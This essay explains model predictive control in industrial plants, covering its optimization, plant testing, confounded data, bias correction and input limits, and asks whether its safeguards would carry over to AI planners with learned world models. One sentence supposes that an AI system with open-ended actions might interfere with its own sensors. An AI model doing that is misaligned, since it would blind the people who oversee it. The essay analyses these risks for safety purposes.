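# Model predictive control as a precedent for AI systems that optimize over forecasts

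## How a model predictive controller works

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of running industrial equipment by computer. At regular intervals, the computer takes measurements from the plant, the physical system it controls, such as a furnace, a distillation column or a robot arm. It forecasts what the plant would do under different sequences of adjustments, finds the sequence with the best forecast, and carries out only the first adjustment in it. At the next interval, it measures again and works out a new sequence. The method developed in oil refineries and chemical works in the 1970s. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) counted more than 4,600 applications by the end of 1999.

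Some AI researchers now want to build general AI on the same loop, with a learned predictor in place of the plant model. Yann LeCun, for example, has compared his design with MPC. Whether such a system would deserve some of the trust that refineries place in their controllers depends on which parts of the loop that trust is based on.

### From measurement to action

An input is a quantity the controller can set, such as a valve position or a fuel flow. An output is a measured quantity the controller has to steer to a target or keep within limits, such as a temperature or the purity of a product. Engineers call inputs "manipulated variables" and outputs "controlled variables". Plants also have disturbances, such as the temperature of the incoming feed, which the controller can often measure but cannot set.

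Each cycle starts with measurements. The computer then runs a model of the plant, a set of equations, forward from the present state to forecast the outputs over a number of future steps called the horizon. An optimizer, which is numerical software, searches over the same horizon for the sequence of input settings that minimizes an objective function. Engineers write this formula in advance to score forecasts, and its value usually grows with the gap between the outputs and their targets. They also write constraints. The optimizer may not break a hard constraint in any plan it returns, but it may break a soft constraint at a penalty. Once the search ends, the computer sends the first setting in the sequence to the plant, and the horizon moves forward one step.

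The controller computes a whole sequence of inputs, even though it uses only one step of it, because plants respond slowly. In the chapter *Model Predictive Control*, Seborg and colleagues (2011) work through a process in which a change of input has no effect for three minutes and takes more than an hour to have its full effect. If the forecast stopped after one minute, every setting of that input would look equally good.

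Most industrial control is simpler than MPC. A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller computes its adjustment from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In its basic form it has no model of the plant, so it responds to a disturbance only after the output has begun to move. MPC usually sits above PID controllers rather than replacing them. In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell describe, an optimizer for the whole site computes economic targets about once a day, and a local optimizer refines them every hour. The MPC layer runs every minute, and the PID loops beneath it regulate individual flows, pressures, temperatures and levels every second. The MPC layer mostly sends those loops new set points, or target values.

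### A heated tank

For example, a tank of liquid loses 1 degree per step to its surroundings, and a heater can add from 0 to 3 degrees per step. The liquid is at 55 degrees, the target is 60, and the horizon is three steps. The cost is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast temperatures and 60.

The model is one line of arithmetic: next temperature = present temperature − 1 + heat. With an unlimited heater, the best plan would be 6, 1, 1, which reaches 60 on the first step and then replaces the heat lost, for a total squared error of zero. Within the heater's limit, the best plan is 3, 3, 2. It gives a forecast of 57, 59 and 60, with squared errors of 9, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. Full heat throughout would end at 61 and bring the total to 11. A gentler start of 2, 3, 3 would also reach 60 on the third step, but its total would be 20.

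The controller applies the plan's first input, 3. Suppose the thermometer then reads 56.5 instead of 57, perhaps because someone lifted the lid. The old plan's remaining inputs, 3 and 2, would now leave the tank at 59.5. The controller discards them and solves again from 56.5. The new plan begins with 3 and then 2.5, with forecast temperatures of 58.5 and 60. The tank reaches its target on time without anyone having to find out what cooled it.

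A lifted lid is the easy case, because it happens once. Suppose instead that the model is wrong and the tank really loses 1.5 degrees every step. The controller goes on computing with a loss of 1:

| Step | Measured | New plan | Forecast | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 3, 3, 2 | 57, 59, 60 | 3 |
| 1 | 56.5 | 3, 2.5, 1 | 58.5, 60, 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 58 | 3, 1, 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 1.5, 1, 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 1.5 |
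| 4 | 59.5 | 1.5, 1, 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 1.5 |

If the controller had followed its original plan without re-solving and then held the heater at 1, the tank would have climbed to 58.5 and then cooled by half a degree every step. Re-solving turns that steady drift into a fixed shortfall of half a degree, even though the model never improves. Commercial controllers add a separate correction to the forecast to remove such offsets. The benefit of re-solving depends on the thermometer showing the error one step after it arises and on the heater having enough spare power to make up for it.

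### The optimization problem in symbols

Qin and Badgwell found that one formula describes, at least approximately, what every product in their survey minimizes. For a plant with a single input and a single output it reads:

```
minimize    Σ(j=1…P)   [ Q·(y(k+j) − r(k+j))² + T·σ(j)² ]
          + Σ(j=0…M−1) [ R·(u(k+j) − uₛ)²     + S·Δu(k+j)² ]

subject to  x(k+j) = f( x(k+j−1), u(k+j−1) )
            y(k+j) = g( x(k+j), u(k+j) )
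            ymin − σ(j) ≤ y(k+j) ≤ ymax + σ(j),   σ(j) ≥ 0
            umin  ≤ u(k+j)  ≤ umax
            Δumin ≤ Δu(k+j) ≤ Δumax
```

Here k is the present step and j counts steps into the future. The input is u, the output is y, and x is the state, meaning everything about the plant's present condition that affects its future. The model consists of the functions f, which gives the next state from the current state and input, and g, which gives the output for each state. The prediction horizon, P, is the number of steps whose outputs count toward the cost. The control horizon, M, is the number of input settings the optimizer chooses; after M steps the forecast holds the input constant.

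The cost function has four terms, each with its own weight. Q penalizes the distance of the output from its desired path r. R penalizes the distance of the input from uₛ, the input at which the plant would ideally settle. S discourages abrupt movement by penalizing Δu, the change in input from one step to the next. T penalizes σ, a slack variable that measures how far the forecast output strays outside its limits. The output limits are therefore soft constraints in this formula, while the limits on the input and its rate of change have no slack and are hard constraints.

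The tank is a special case in which the state and the output are both the temperature, P and M are both 3, Q is 1, and the other weights are 0. The input must stay between 0 and 3, but there are no limits on the temperature or the rate of change.

Small changes in the weights change the behaviour, sometimes in ways the engineer did not intend. If S is 1 in the tank example and the heater was at 1 beforehand, the best plan becomes 3, 3, 2.5, and the forecast ends at 60.5, above the target. The plan overshoots because turning the heater down by a full degree on the last step would add 1 to the cost, while turning it down by half a degree and overshooting by half a degree adds only 0.5. Large controllers involve hundreds of such trade-offs at once. Qin and Badgwell cite Prett and García's 1988 complaint that a designer who has to combine many objectives into one function cannot express the plant's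 true requirements. Some vendors responded by splitting the problem. The French product HIECON, for example, optimizes the outputs first, then uses any remaining freedom to improve the inputs, so nobody has to weigh one against the other.

When the model is linear and the cost consists of squared terms, the controller solves a quadratic program, one of the simplest kinds of optimization problem. With suitable weights, the problem has a single best solution, which standard software finds reliably. A few products accept approximate solutions to save time, and nonlinear models need methods that take more computation and work through a series of linear approximations. But most applications in the survey used linear models, for which the optimizer's answer is, for practical purposes, the best plan the model allows. Any remaining fault lies in the model, the cost or the constraints.

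### Origins in the refinery

Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, before anyone could put the idea to use. Lee and Markus set out the full cycle in a 1967 textbook, in which the controller measures the state, computes a control sequence very rapidly, uses the first portion for a short time, and then measures again. Meanwhile, theorists had developed a different method, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, from Rudolf Kalman's work in the early 1960s. LQG did well in aerospace, where engineers could afford accurate physical models, but it was little used in refineries and chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell attribute this partly to the fact that LQG did not address constraints and partly to culture, since plant engineers either had not encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

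Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, listed six requirements for a control algorithm in his 1969 proposal for a doctoral thesis, which Skogestad and Adams (2025) published in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*. The first is that a profit criterion, rather than the size of an error, should determine how the inputs move. Others are that the algorithm should plan future moves, use feedback to compensate for prediction errors, and respect the limited range of valves and compressors.

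Cutler got the chance to try it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He managed the catalytic cracking department, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, so he needed nobody's permission. He wrote a program to adjust the fuel to the cracker's preheat furnace. Then a feed pump failed, and the temperature of the oil entering the furnace fell by 75 degrees in ten minutes. Cutler told the trade magazine Control Global some thirty years later that the program used the measured drop to adjust the fuel early, and that the furnace's outlet temperature fell by only 2 or 3 degrees, compared with the usual 25 to 30 under a PID controller. This is one inventor's recollection of one event, but it shows the benefit of acting on a forecast. By Cutler's own account, this first version did not consider constraints. In 1983, Shell's engineers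 presented a later version that included limits on inputs and outputs explicitly in the optimization.

In France, Jacques Richalet and his colleagues at the firm ADERSA were building much the same thing. They presented it at a conference in 1976 and in a journal two years later. The journal paper, *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978), reported that their software had controlled a dozen large industrial processes for more than a year. The software already handled limits on the size and speed of input changes. In *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, Skogestad (2025) thinks Cutler and Richalet probably did not know of each other's work before 1979. Skogestad and Adams still insist that credit for the work at Shell belongs to Cutler alone and not to the company.

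### Profit at the edge of the constraints

Refineries adopted MPC to run their plants closer to the most profitable operating point. Richalet and colleagues say that the money saved by steadier control alone is usually negligible. The most profitable point for a process unit often lies where several constraints meet, such as the highest temperature the metal can bear and the lowest purity the customer will accept. A controller that lets the outputs fluctuate has to aim well inside those limits, and every bit of that margin wastes fuel or product.

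Suppose a product's quality must stay above some limit in 95 percent of cases. If the quality fluctuates widely, the operators must set the target far above the limit, and the plant makes a better product than customers pay for. If the fluctuation is reduced, the operators can move the target closer to the limit with no more violations than before. On a refinery distillation column, the new controller cut the variance of two temperatures to a quarter of its previous level. This halved the standard deviation, and it also halved the margin the operators needed if the fluctuations kept the same general shape.

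The team estimated that the gain on that column was about $150,000 a year, from extra output of the most valuable product. At a PVC plant, two more columns saved an estimated $120,000 and $100,000 a year. These figures are in 1970s dollars, and they are the developers' estimates of their own product's value. The mechanism behind the gains is less open to doubt, and Cutler had identified it separately. He observed in his 1969 proposal that optimization by definition pushes a process against some set of constraints, so an algorithm with an economic purpose must be able to approach a limit without crossing it.

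The savings figures do not show that staff at the PVC plant used the better control to run with thinner margins. The saving came from one column, where they lowered the minimum flow in stages from 45 tonnes an hour to 32 as their confidence grew over a year. A controller run this way depends more heavily on its forecasts than the one it replaced, and Seborg and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can make matters worse instead of better.

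### MPC as a predictor-plus-optimizer system

A predictor-plus-optimizer system chooses actions by searching for the one whose forecast outcome scores best. MPC fits this definition because the functions f and g are the predictor, the cost function supplies the score, and the quadratic-programming software does the search within the constraints. A PID controller doesn't fit, because it computes its action from a fixed formula without comparing alternatives. An AI system would fit if it used a learned model of the world to forecast the consequences of possible actions and then took the action with the best forecast.

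Belonging to this class is not evidence that a system is safe. The search returns the plan that scores best on the forecast, whether or not the forecast is right. This does little harm in the tank. The only number in the model that could be wrong is the heat loss, which an engineer can check with a thermometer and a clock, and the only action is a setting between 0 and 3. Industrial controllers are far bigger (the largest that Qin and Badgwell list has 603 outputs and 283 inputs), but their actions are also settings of known equipment within numerical limits.

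The AI proposals change both the predictor and the actions. A general predictor is a learned model that forecasts outcomes across many domains, including what people will do, and no plant test covers that range. Open-ended actions, such as arbitrary text, code or messages, cannot be listed or bounded in advance. Anyone who cites MPC as a precedent for such a system therefore has to establish which features made MPC dependable, and whether those features still work with a general predictor and open-ended actions. Measuring again before every step, which looks like the easiest feature to carry over, worked in the tank because the error appeared on the thermometer within one step and the heater could make up for it. When the action is a message that someone has already read, or a program already running on somebody else's machine, the error may not appear that soon and the system may be unable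 to correct it.

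## Building the forecasting model and correcting it from measurements

The heated tank's model had only one number that could be wrong. A crude-oil unit with 18 inputs and 35 outputs has up to 630 input-output relationships, each with its own size, speed and delay. Working them all out from physics and chemistry usually costs too much, so engineers mostly find them by experiment, changing each input and recording how the outputs respond.

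A model built this way predicts the effect of an action, which is what an optimizer needs. A model fitted to records of past operation describes what usually happened when somebody took that action, which can have the opposite sign from the action's effect.

### Plant tests

The basic experiment is to change one input, hold the others constant, and record each output until it settles. Suppose an engineer opens a fuel valve by 1 percent, and the temperature is up by 0.5 degrees after one time step, 1.2 after two, 1.7 after three, and 2 from then on. Those four numbers are a complete model of the valve's effect, which engineers call a step-response model. The final value, 2 degrees per percent, is the gain. To forecast the effect of several moves, the computer adds their separate responses, so opening the valve by another 1 percent one time step later would raise the temperature by a total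 of 0.5, 1.7, 2.9, 3.7, and finally 4 degrees. This works only while the plant is close to linear, meaning twice the move has twice the effect. Industrial models of this kind typically need 30 to 120 numbers per response.

In the tests that Qin and Badgwell describe, engineers watch the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days and step each input 8 to 15 times. The steps must be large enough to make the response at least six times as large as the noise. Operators may intervene to avert a critical situation, but they may not make correlated moves, such as raising the fuel whenever they raise the feed. The engineers cut out any data that a disturbance spoils. Before the finished controller takes over, they run it without letting it act and compare its forecasts with what the plant does.

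The test is useful because the engineers time the steps without regard to what the plant is doing, so if the temperature repeatedly rises after the valve opens, the valve is the cause.

Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues note in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that the experiments with the best data are also the most likely to push a plant outside its operating limits, and that some plants accept a short-term loss of production or quality to get a good model. In *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, Zhu and Patwardhan describe a faster way to test a plant, which they tried on a crude unit at Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery. The unit's controller was almost five years old, and equipment changes had made its model inaccurate. Engineers estimated that a conventional test would take two to three weeks. The new software moved all 18 inputs at once while the old controller kept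 running, and finished the test in 4.5 days.

The software also graded each fitted relationship from A to D by comparing its statistical error bound with the size of the response. The share of relationships graded A or B was 26 percent after one day and 51 percent after four. Some relationships in the old model turned out to be uncertain. Zhu and Patwardhan say that engineers previously had no hard measure of model quality, and that questionable models often ended up in controllers. Much of a working model may therefore be weak, even in an industry that tests its models.

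Test results are also valid only for a limited range of conditions and a limited time. A model fitted to test data interpolates between the tested conditions, and Qin and Badgwell warn against expecting it to be accurate outside them. Even within that range, the model becomes less accurate as the feedstock changes and equipment and instruments wear. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) notes that data from a different operating regime are no longer relevant for modelling. In a Japanese survey that Forbes and colleagues cite, a third of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

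### What operating records leave out

A refinery already has years of records, and fitting a model to them would cost almost nothing. But those records come from a plant whose operators were usually making sensible adjustments as conditions changed, which can make it hard to separate the effects of the adjustments from the effects of the conditions.

Suppose the true change in a furnace's temperature is 2u + d, where u is the change in heat and d is a disturbance, such as colder feed, that no instrument records. An experienced operator notices the disturbance and partly offsets it by setting u = −0.4d. The records then look like this, without the first column:

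| Disturbance, d | Heat, u | Temperature, 2u + d |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +4 | −2 |
| −5 | +2 | −1 |
| +5 | −2 | +1 |
| +10 | −4 | +2 |

Every row fits the formula "temperature change = −0.5 × heat change" exactly. As long as the operator keeps controlling the heat, the formula also forecasts new rows perfectly. But an optimizer that uses the formula to raise the temperature by 1 degree will turn the heat down by 2 units, and with no disturbance present, the furnace will cool by 4 degrees.

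Statisticians call this confounding. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, writes the two quantities as p(Y | H, A) and P(Y | H, do(A)). The first is the distribution of outcomes Y among recorded cases with history H in which somebody took action A. The second is the distribution of outcomes if the controller sets the action to A, whatever the circumstances. The two are equal under three conditions. An action's recorded outcome must be the same as if the controller had set that action. Given the history, the choice of action must carry no further information about what would have happened anyway. Every action under consideration must also have some chance of being taken in every situation.

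The furnace records fail the second condition because the operator knew the feed temperature and the records don't include it. Installing a feed thermometer would fix that, but the records would then fail the third condition. The operator always responds to the same feed temperature in the same way, so the records would contain no case of the same feed with a different amount of heat.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. The table fits a furnace with a gain of 2 and a careful operator, but it fits equally well a furnace with a gain of −0.5 and no disturbances. Yu proves a general result of this sort by constructing a family of environments with two possible actions. A learner with only observational records, however many, must do worse than the best possible choice in at least one of these environments, but a single informative intervention is enough to avoid any loss. For the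 furnace, the intervention is to add one unit of heat while the feed is steady and see whether the temperature rises by 2 or falls by 0.5.

Control engineers have long known about the problem, because any working feedback controller behaves like the operator. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that feedback makes a plant's inputs correlate with its disturbances, which makes a model harder to fit. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which an engineer can work out two properties of a process only if the data were recorded without a controller.

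The usual remedy is to leave the controller on and add a test signal w that is unrelated to the disturbances. At the furnace, the heat becomes w − 0.4d, so the temperature change is 2(w − 0.4d) + d, or 2w + 0.2d. Since w and d are unrelated, comparing the temperature with the test signal alone gives the right gain of 2. The Ras Tanura software likewise added its test signals to the running controller's commands. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* describes a similar arrangement in mobile wireless systems, where every data packet includes a stretch that carries no information. This stretch takes up valuable capacity, but the link stops working without it.

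### World models trained on recorded behaviour

The AI counterpart of the plant model is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Much of the available training data consists of recordings of people or robots pursuing their own goals, so it resembles the operator's records more than a plant test.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes action-conditioned models, which take the proposed action as an input, from unconditioned ones, which predict what comes next from the history alone. An unconditioned model averages over what people in the data tended to do, which limits its use for planning. But a model can take the action as an input and still be unreliable, as the furnace formula with the slope of −0.5 is.

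In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in several current world models. In one of their training tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent is far from the block in expert demonstrations, it nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next frame fairly well without using the action. To test for this, they held the state fixed, substituted other actions, and measured how much the internal representation of one model, LeWorldModel, changed. It changed less in states where the expert's goal left little choice of action, and the same pattern appeared in three other environments. They caution that a weak response to the action doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

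They also let an MPC planner use the models on tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. In Avoid-T, the agent has to steer clear of the block, and in Stack-T it has to handle the block in a new way. The individual positions and actions were all within the range of the training data, and only their combinations were unusual. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models:

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
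|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| Transformer given exact positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

Confounding is only part of the explanation. The transformer in the last row received exact positions instead of images and did well on Avoid-T, so the failures there probably come largely from how the other models process images. On Stack-T, where contact matters, performance dropped even with exact positions. The Sensorimotor World Model, which is trained partly to infer the action between two successive states, maintained its performance on Avoid-T but not on Stack-T. The planner also carried out 25 steps before measuring again, so it got far less feedback than an industrial controller does. Still, a high score on the training task poorly predicted how a model would perform when the planner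 was given a goal the experts hadn't pursued.

The same issue comes up in other fields. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) shows that a driving model's forecast for a given action equals the effect of taking that action only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. A driver who brakes for a child outside the camera's view breaks that condition. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in AI agents made up of several language-model modules, hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and its outcome, and the resulting error can spread from module to module. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that video of people has no recorded actions, so another model has to infer them. Where the assumptions behind a causal reading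 may fail, it recommends measuring a model's errors by resetting the environment and carrying out alternative actions, which is close to a plant test.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) builds such tests into training. It saves the complete state of a simulator, runs it forward twice with different actions, and trains the model on the difference between the two futures. A comparison model is trained on the same runs, but not on that difference. When LeWorldModel was fine-tuned, the method reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 percent relative to the comparison model, measured in the model's internal representation. Measured in physical terms, the reduction was 13.5 percent on natural action sequences. In a robot-pushing task with altered mass and friction, the method reduced the error by about 20 percent for pairs in which the block moved, but models trained this way from scratch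 became more than 50 percent worse at predicting the actual outcome. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided this problem. The method hasn't yet produced better plans. The success rate of a planner with the added training was within 3 percentage points of the original's.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to the same state. Randomizing actions is easier to do outside a simulator. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) has the demonstrators vary their actions at random, much as the refinery software adds a test signal. More variation reduced the model's error on unfamiliar behaviour, by up to a factor of 100 when the other agents were adversarial. Across 1,240 trained models, the amount of variation explained the accuracy, and the quality of the causal graph that the researchers recovered from the data had no separate effect. For a general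 predictor, the equivalent would be a large number of randomized actions in the world, including actions that affect people, and many of the most important actions are ones nobody would take at random.

### Correcting the forecast from the last measurement

Most products in the 2003 survey remove lasting offsets like the tank's with a simple correction called a bias update. The controller subtracts its forecast of the present output from the measured value and adds the difference, the bias, to all its later forecasts.

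Suppose the model is y = 2u and the target is 60. The controller sets u to 30 and forecasts 60, but the thermometer reads 57, so the bias is −3. The corrected forecast is 2u − 3, which equals 60 when u is 31.5. If the cause is a constant heat loss of 3 degrees, the next reading will be exactly 60. If instead the heater's gain is 1.9 rather than 2, the next reading will be 59.85 and the one after that 59.99.

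This works only if the model is roughly right about the effect of the input. Write m for the gain in the model, g for the true gain, r for the target and d for a constant disturbance. To keep the algebra short, assume that the plant settles within one step:

```
true plant:        y(k) = g·u(k) + d
bias:              b(k) = y(k) − m·u(k)
next input:        m·u(k+1) + b(k) = r
                   so  u(k+1) = u(k) + [r − y(k)] / m

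error:             e(k) = r − y(k)
                   so  e(k+1) = (1 − g/m)·e(k)
```

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g/m, where g is the true gain and m is the model gain. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so g/m must lie between 0 and 2.

| True gain ÷ model gain | Factor per step | Successive errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
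| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| −4 | 5 | 8, 40, 200, 1000 |

The last row shows the furnace model fitted to the operator's records, with a model gain of −0.5 and a true gain of 2. Each correction makes the error five times as large, because the controller turns the heat down when the furnace is too cold. In a real plant the heater would soon reach its lower limit and stay there.

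Engineers can make a controller more cautious by having it carry out only part of each correction. If it makes half the correction, the factor becomes 1 − 0.5g/m, and the error shrinks as long as the ratio g/m is positive and below 4, instead of below 2. This helps when the model understates the gain, but not when it has the wrong sign, because the error then grows however small the correction is.

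Some industrial products have safeguards against this. In the system that Zhu and Patwardhan describe, the user fills in a table of expected signs, and the controller uses a fitted relationship only if its grade is at least C and its sign matches the table. Another product, Process Perfecter, takes the long-run part of its model from historical records, but its designers put bounds on the gains. Both precautions require someone to know roughly what the answer should be. Any engineer knows that more fuel makes a furnace hotter, but it is much harder to say whether a reassuring letter from a bank will make its customers more or less likely to withdraw their money.

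The condition also shows how much random variation the records would need for the bias update to converge. Suppose the furnace operator adds random moves as large, on average, as the deliberate ones, and an analyst compares the temperature with the total heat, without separating out the random part. The fitted gain rises from −0.5 to 0.75. The sign is now right, but 2 divided by 0.75 is about 2.7, so the bias update still diverges. With random moves three times as large, the fitted gain is 1.75 and the correction works well.

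Delay narrows the range further. If measurements arrive one step late and the model doesn't allow for it, the ratio has to lie between 0 and 1, and even a controller with exactly the right gain will oscillate forever. With ten steps of such delay, the upper limit is about 0.15, so the controller has to correct errors slowly, in very small steps. MPC can handle a delay that its model includes, and plant models routinely include delays. But when a system acts on people or institutions, it may be unclear whether the consequences will appear in a day or in a year.

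As with the tank, the errors have to show up quickly on an instrument, and the controller has to be able to undo them. If the first error had cracked a pipe, adjusting the heater later would not have repaired it.

### Errors that the instruments miss

Suppose the thermometer drifts and reads 0.1 degrees lower each day. The controller keeps the reading at 60 by adding heat. After a month, the input is 31.5, the bias is −3, the reading is 60 and the true temperature is 63. The input, bias and reading are the same as in the case where the bias update worked perfectly, so the controller cannot distinguish a cold furnace from a faulty thermometer.

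Qin and Badgwell found that most products detected a sensor that had failed completely and was reading outside preset limits, but generally missed bias and slow drift within the normal range. Their data come from vendors in 1999, and later products may do better. Any method of catching drift needs a second source of information, such as another thermometer or a laboratory sample. A thermometer drifts by accident, but a system with open-ended actions might also be able to interfere with its sensors.

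Controllers respond more strictly when a measurement fails completely. In two of the products, DMC-plus and RMPCT, the controller turns itself off at once if it loses a measurement that the engineers have marked as critical. If the measurement isn't critical, the controller substitutes its own forecast, so it has no feedback on that output, and RMPCT stops trying to control the output after a set time. For slow chemical analysers, a counter disables control of the output if too many cycles pass without a new result. The designers of these products let a controller act on an unchecked forecast only briefly. But many of the outcomes people would want a general AI system to forecast, such as whether a policy has made a town safer, are measured only once a year or not at all.

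One product in the survey, Aspen Target, also checks as it runs whether its model is fit to use. It combines a linear model with a neural network. Networks of this type become unreliable outside the range of their training data, where their slope falls towards zero. This is dangerous in a controller because a slope near zero means a model gain near zero, so the ratio of true gain to model gain becomes very large and the corrections overshoot. Aspen Target therefore computes a model confidence index. When the index is low, the controller gradually fades out the network until it relies on the linear model alone.

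The index deals with extrapolation, and it needs a simpler model to fall back on. It's unclear what the fallback would be for a general predictor, since there is no rough linear model of how people respond to arbitrary text. The index would also miss the fault in the furnace records, because the operator often used the heater settings that the optimizer considers. The tasks that Nam and colleagues designed would pass a check on each variable separately, because every variable was within its usual range. Even a reliable index only identifies where the model is weak. Without one, an optimizer may favour those places if the model's errors there make a plan look good.

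### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A controller's forecast that a valve setting will bring a furnace to 60 degrees can affect the temperature only through that setting, which is already in the model. Operators, however, can respond to the forecast itself. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing them the predicted values, because operators who don't understand a controller's moves may switch it off for the rest of the shift. But the operators' behaviour isn't one of the outputs the controller forecasts.

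When a model predicts what people will do, its forecast can affect the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose a clinic would have a 60-minute wait if it published no forecast, and each minute in a published forecast deters enough patients to shorten the wait by half a minute. The wait is then 60 − 0.5f, where f is the forecast in minutes. If the clinic publishes 60, the wait will be 30. If it publishes 30 the next day, the wait will be 45. Publishing 45 gives 37.5, and if the clinic keeps publishing the previous day's wait, the forecasts settle at 40, the only forecast that matches the wait it produces.

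It settles because the patients' response is mild. If a forecast f leads to an outcome of a + b·f, and each new forecast equals the last outcome, every round multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by b. The corrections converge only if b is between −1 and 1. If patients respond three times as strongly, b is −1.5 and the self-consistent forecast is 24 minutes. Starting from a forecast of 30, the waits will then be 15, 37.5 and 3.75 minutes, each further from 24 than the one before. The clinic cannot estimate b from records made before it published forecasts.

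Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people read it. If a trusted source forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the source forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast can be accurate, so training a system only for accuracy doesn't favor the harmless one. Once people read the system's forecasts, choosing between them is an action with consequences, even though it isn't listed as an input. Keeping the forecasts secret helps only partly, because depositors can also draw conclusions from what the system does.

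A test can measure how people respond, but the result goes out of date sooner than a measurement of a valve's gain, which is much the same at the fifteenth step as at the first. When a bank sends its customers a fifteenth warning, they remember what happened after the first fourteen, so a response measured at the start of the test may no longer hold by the end.

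## Limiting the actions the optimizer may choose

A wrong forecast about an action does harm only if the controller can take that action, and an industrial controller can take very few. Its action set, everything the optimizer may choose from, is a fixed list of inputs, each with a minimum, a maximum and usually a limit on how far it may move in one step.

The tank's only input is a heater that adds between 0 and 3 degrees per step. The aircraft in Jones and Zeilinger's *Theory in Model Predictive Control* also has one input, the angle of the elevator (the flap on the tail that raises or lowers the nose). The angle must stay within 0.262 radians (15 degrees) of neutral and may change by at most 0.524 radians per second, so the elevator takes at least a second to move from one limit to the other. Limits like these often come from the equipment. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*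 gives the example of a flow that cannot fall below zero or exceed what the pump, valve and pipes can carry. All the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed accept such limits as hard constraints, and one, PFC, can also limit acceleration, which is useful for mechanical servo systems.

The list can get shorter while the plant is running. If a valve is already fully open, the controller may only close it. If an operator takes over an input, the controller treats that input as a disturbance. But the controller cannot add to the list.

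### What the limits achieve

A limit on an input holds whether or not the model is right, because the controller sets the input directly. The heater stays between 0 and 3 even if the model has the wrong sign. The limit also holds when the search for a plan is poor. PFC searches for the best plan while ignoring the limits, then reduces any setting above the maximum to the maximum. Qin and Badgwell say this reduces performance by an amount that is difficult to predict, but the heater still never exceeds 3.

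The optimizer can also nearly always find a plan within the limits, since it can leave the heater at its current setting. According to MathWorks' *Specify Constraints*, a guide for users of the firm's MPC software, a valid plan always exists if the only limits are minimum and maximum settings, or if the only limits are on the rate of change, but the two kinds can conflict when combined. Suppose a more powerful heater has a maximum of 3 and may change by 1 per step, and an operator has turned it up to 5 by hand. The next setting must be at most 3 and at least 4, which is impossible, so the controller reports an error and leaves the heater at 5, possibly permanently. MathWorks advises engineers to make one of the two limits soft. A valid plan is less certain when outputs are limited, because a large disturbance can push the temperature out of range whatever the heater does.

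Input limits also cap the harm from one bad step. Suppose the heater is at 1, which just replaces the lost heat, when a faulty model leads the controller to demand full heat. The tank warms by 2 degrees in that step. If the heater setting can change by only 0.5 per step, the tank warms by half a degree instead. If the fault persists, the heat still builds up, and after four steps the tank is 5 degrees too hot, compared with 8 without the rate limit. But the slower rise gives the operators more time to notice. They can also work out in advance what the worst step would do and check that the tank can withstand it.

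Engineers can use the same limits to keep a plant near the conditions they tested. If they tested a valve between 40 and 60 percent open, they can confine the controller to that range. The optimizer can still combine ordinary settings in ways they didn't test, so the limits exclude only some of the plans that score well because of a model error.

Finally, the limits keep the optimization problem solvable. Each plan for the tank consists of three heater settings between 0 and 3, so the possible plans fill a cube. The cube is convex, which means any blend of two valid plans is also valid. A rate limit cuts off parts of the cube that depend on the previous heater setting, but *Adaptive MPC for Constrained Trajectory Tracking of Uncertain LTI System* (2026) notes that what remains is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. The cost function is a sum of squares and is shaped like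 a bowl, so an optimizer that keeps moving downhill within the polytope cannot get stuck at a false minimum.

*Fast Gradient Method for Model Predictive Control* (2020) gives conditions under which exactly one plan is best. The objective must penalize every input, the inputs must be able to steer the whole state, and every part of the state must eventually affect the objective. When these conditions hold and the solver is accurate, engineers who rerun the same situation get the same plan, so a test of the controller is good evidence of what it will do later. Even one on-off switch would complicate the problem, because the optimizer could not choose a value between on and off.

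### Actions that are not on the list

The tank's controller cannot unplug the thermometer, change its own target or send the operator an email requesting a bigger heater. The optimizer searches only the list of allowed actions, and these aren't on it. A refinery therefore doesn't need a rule to stop its controller from emailing operators.

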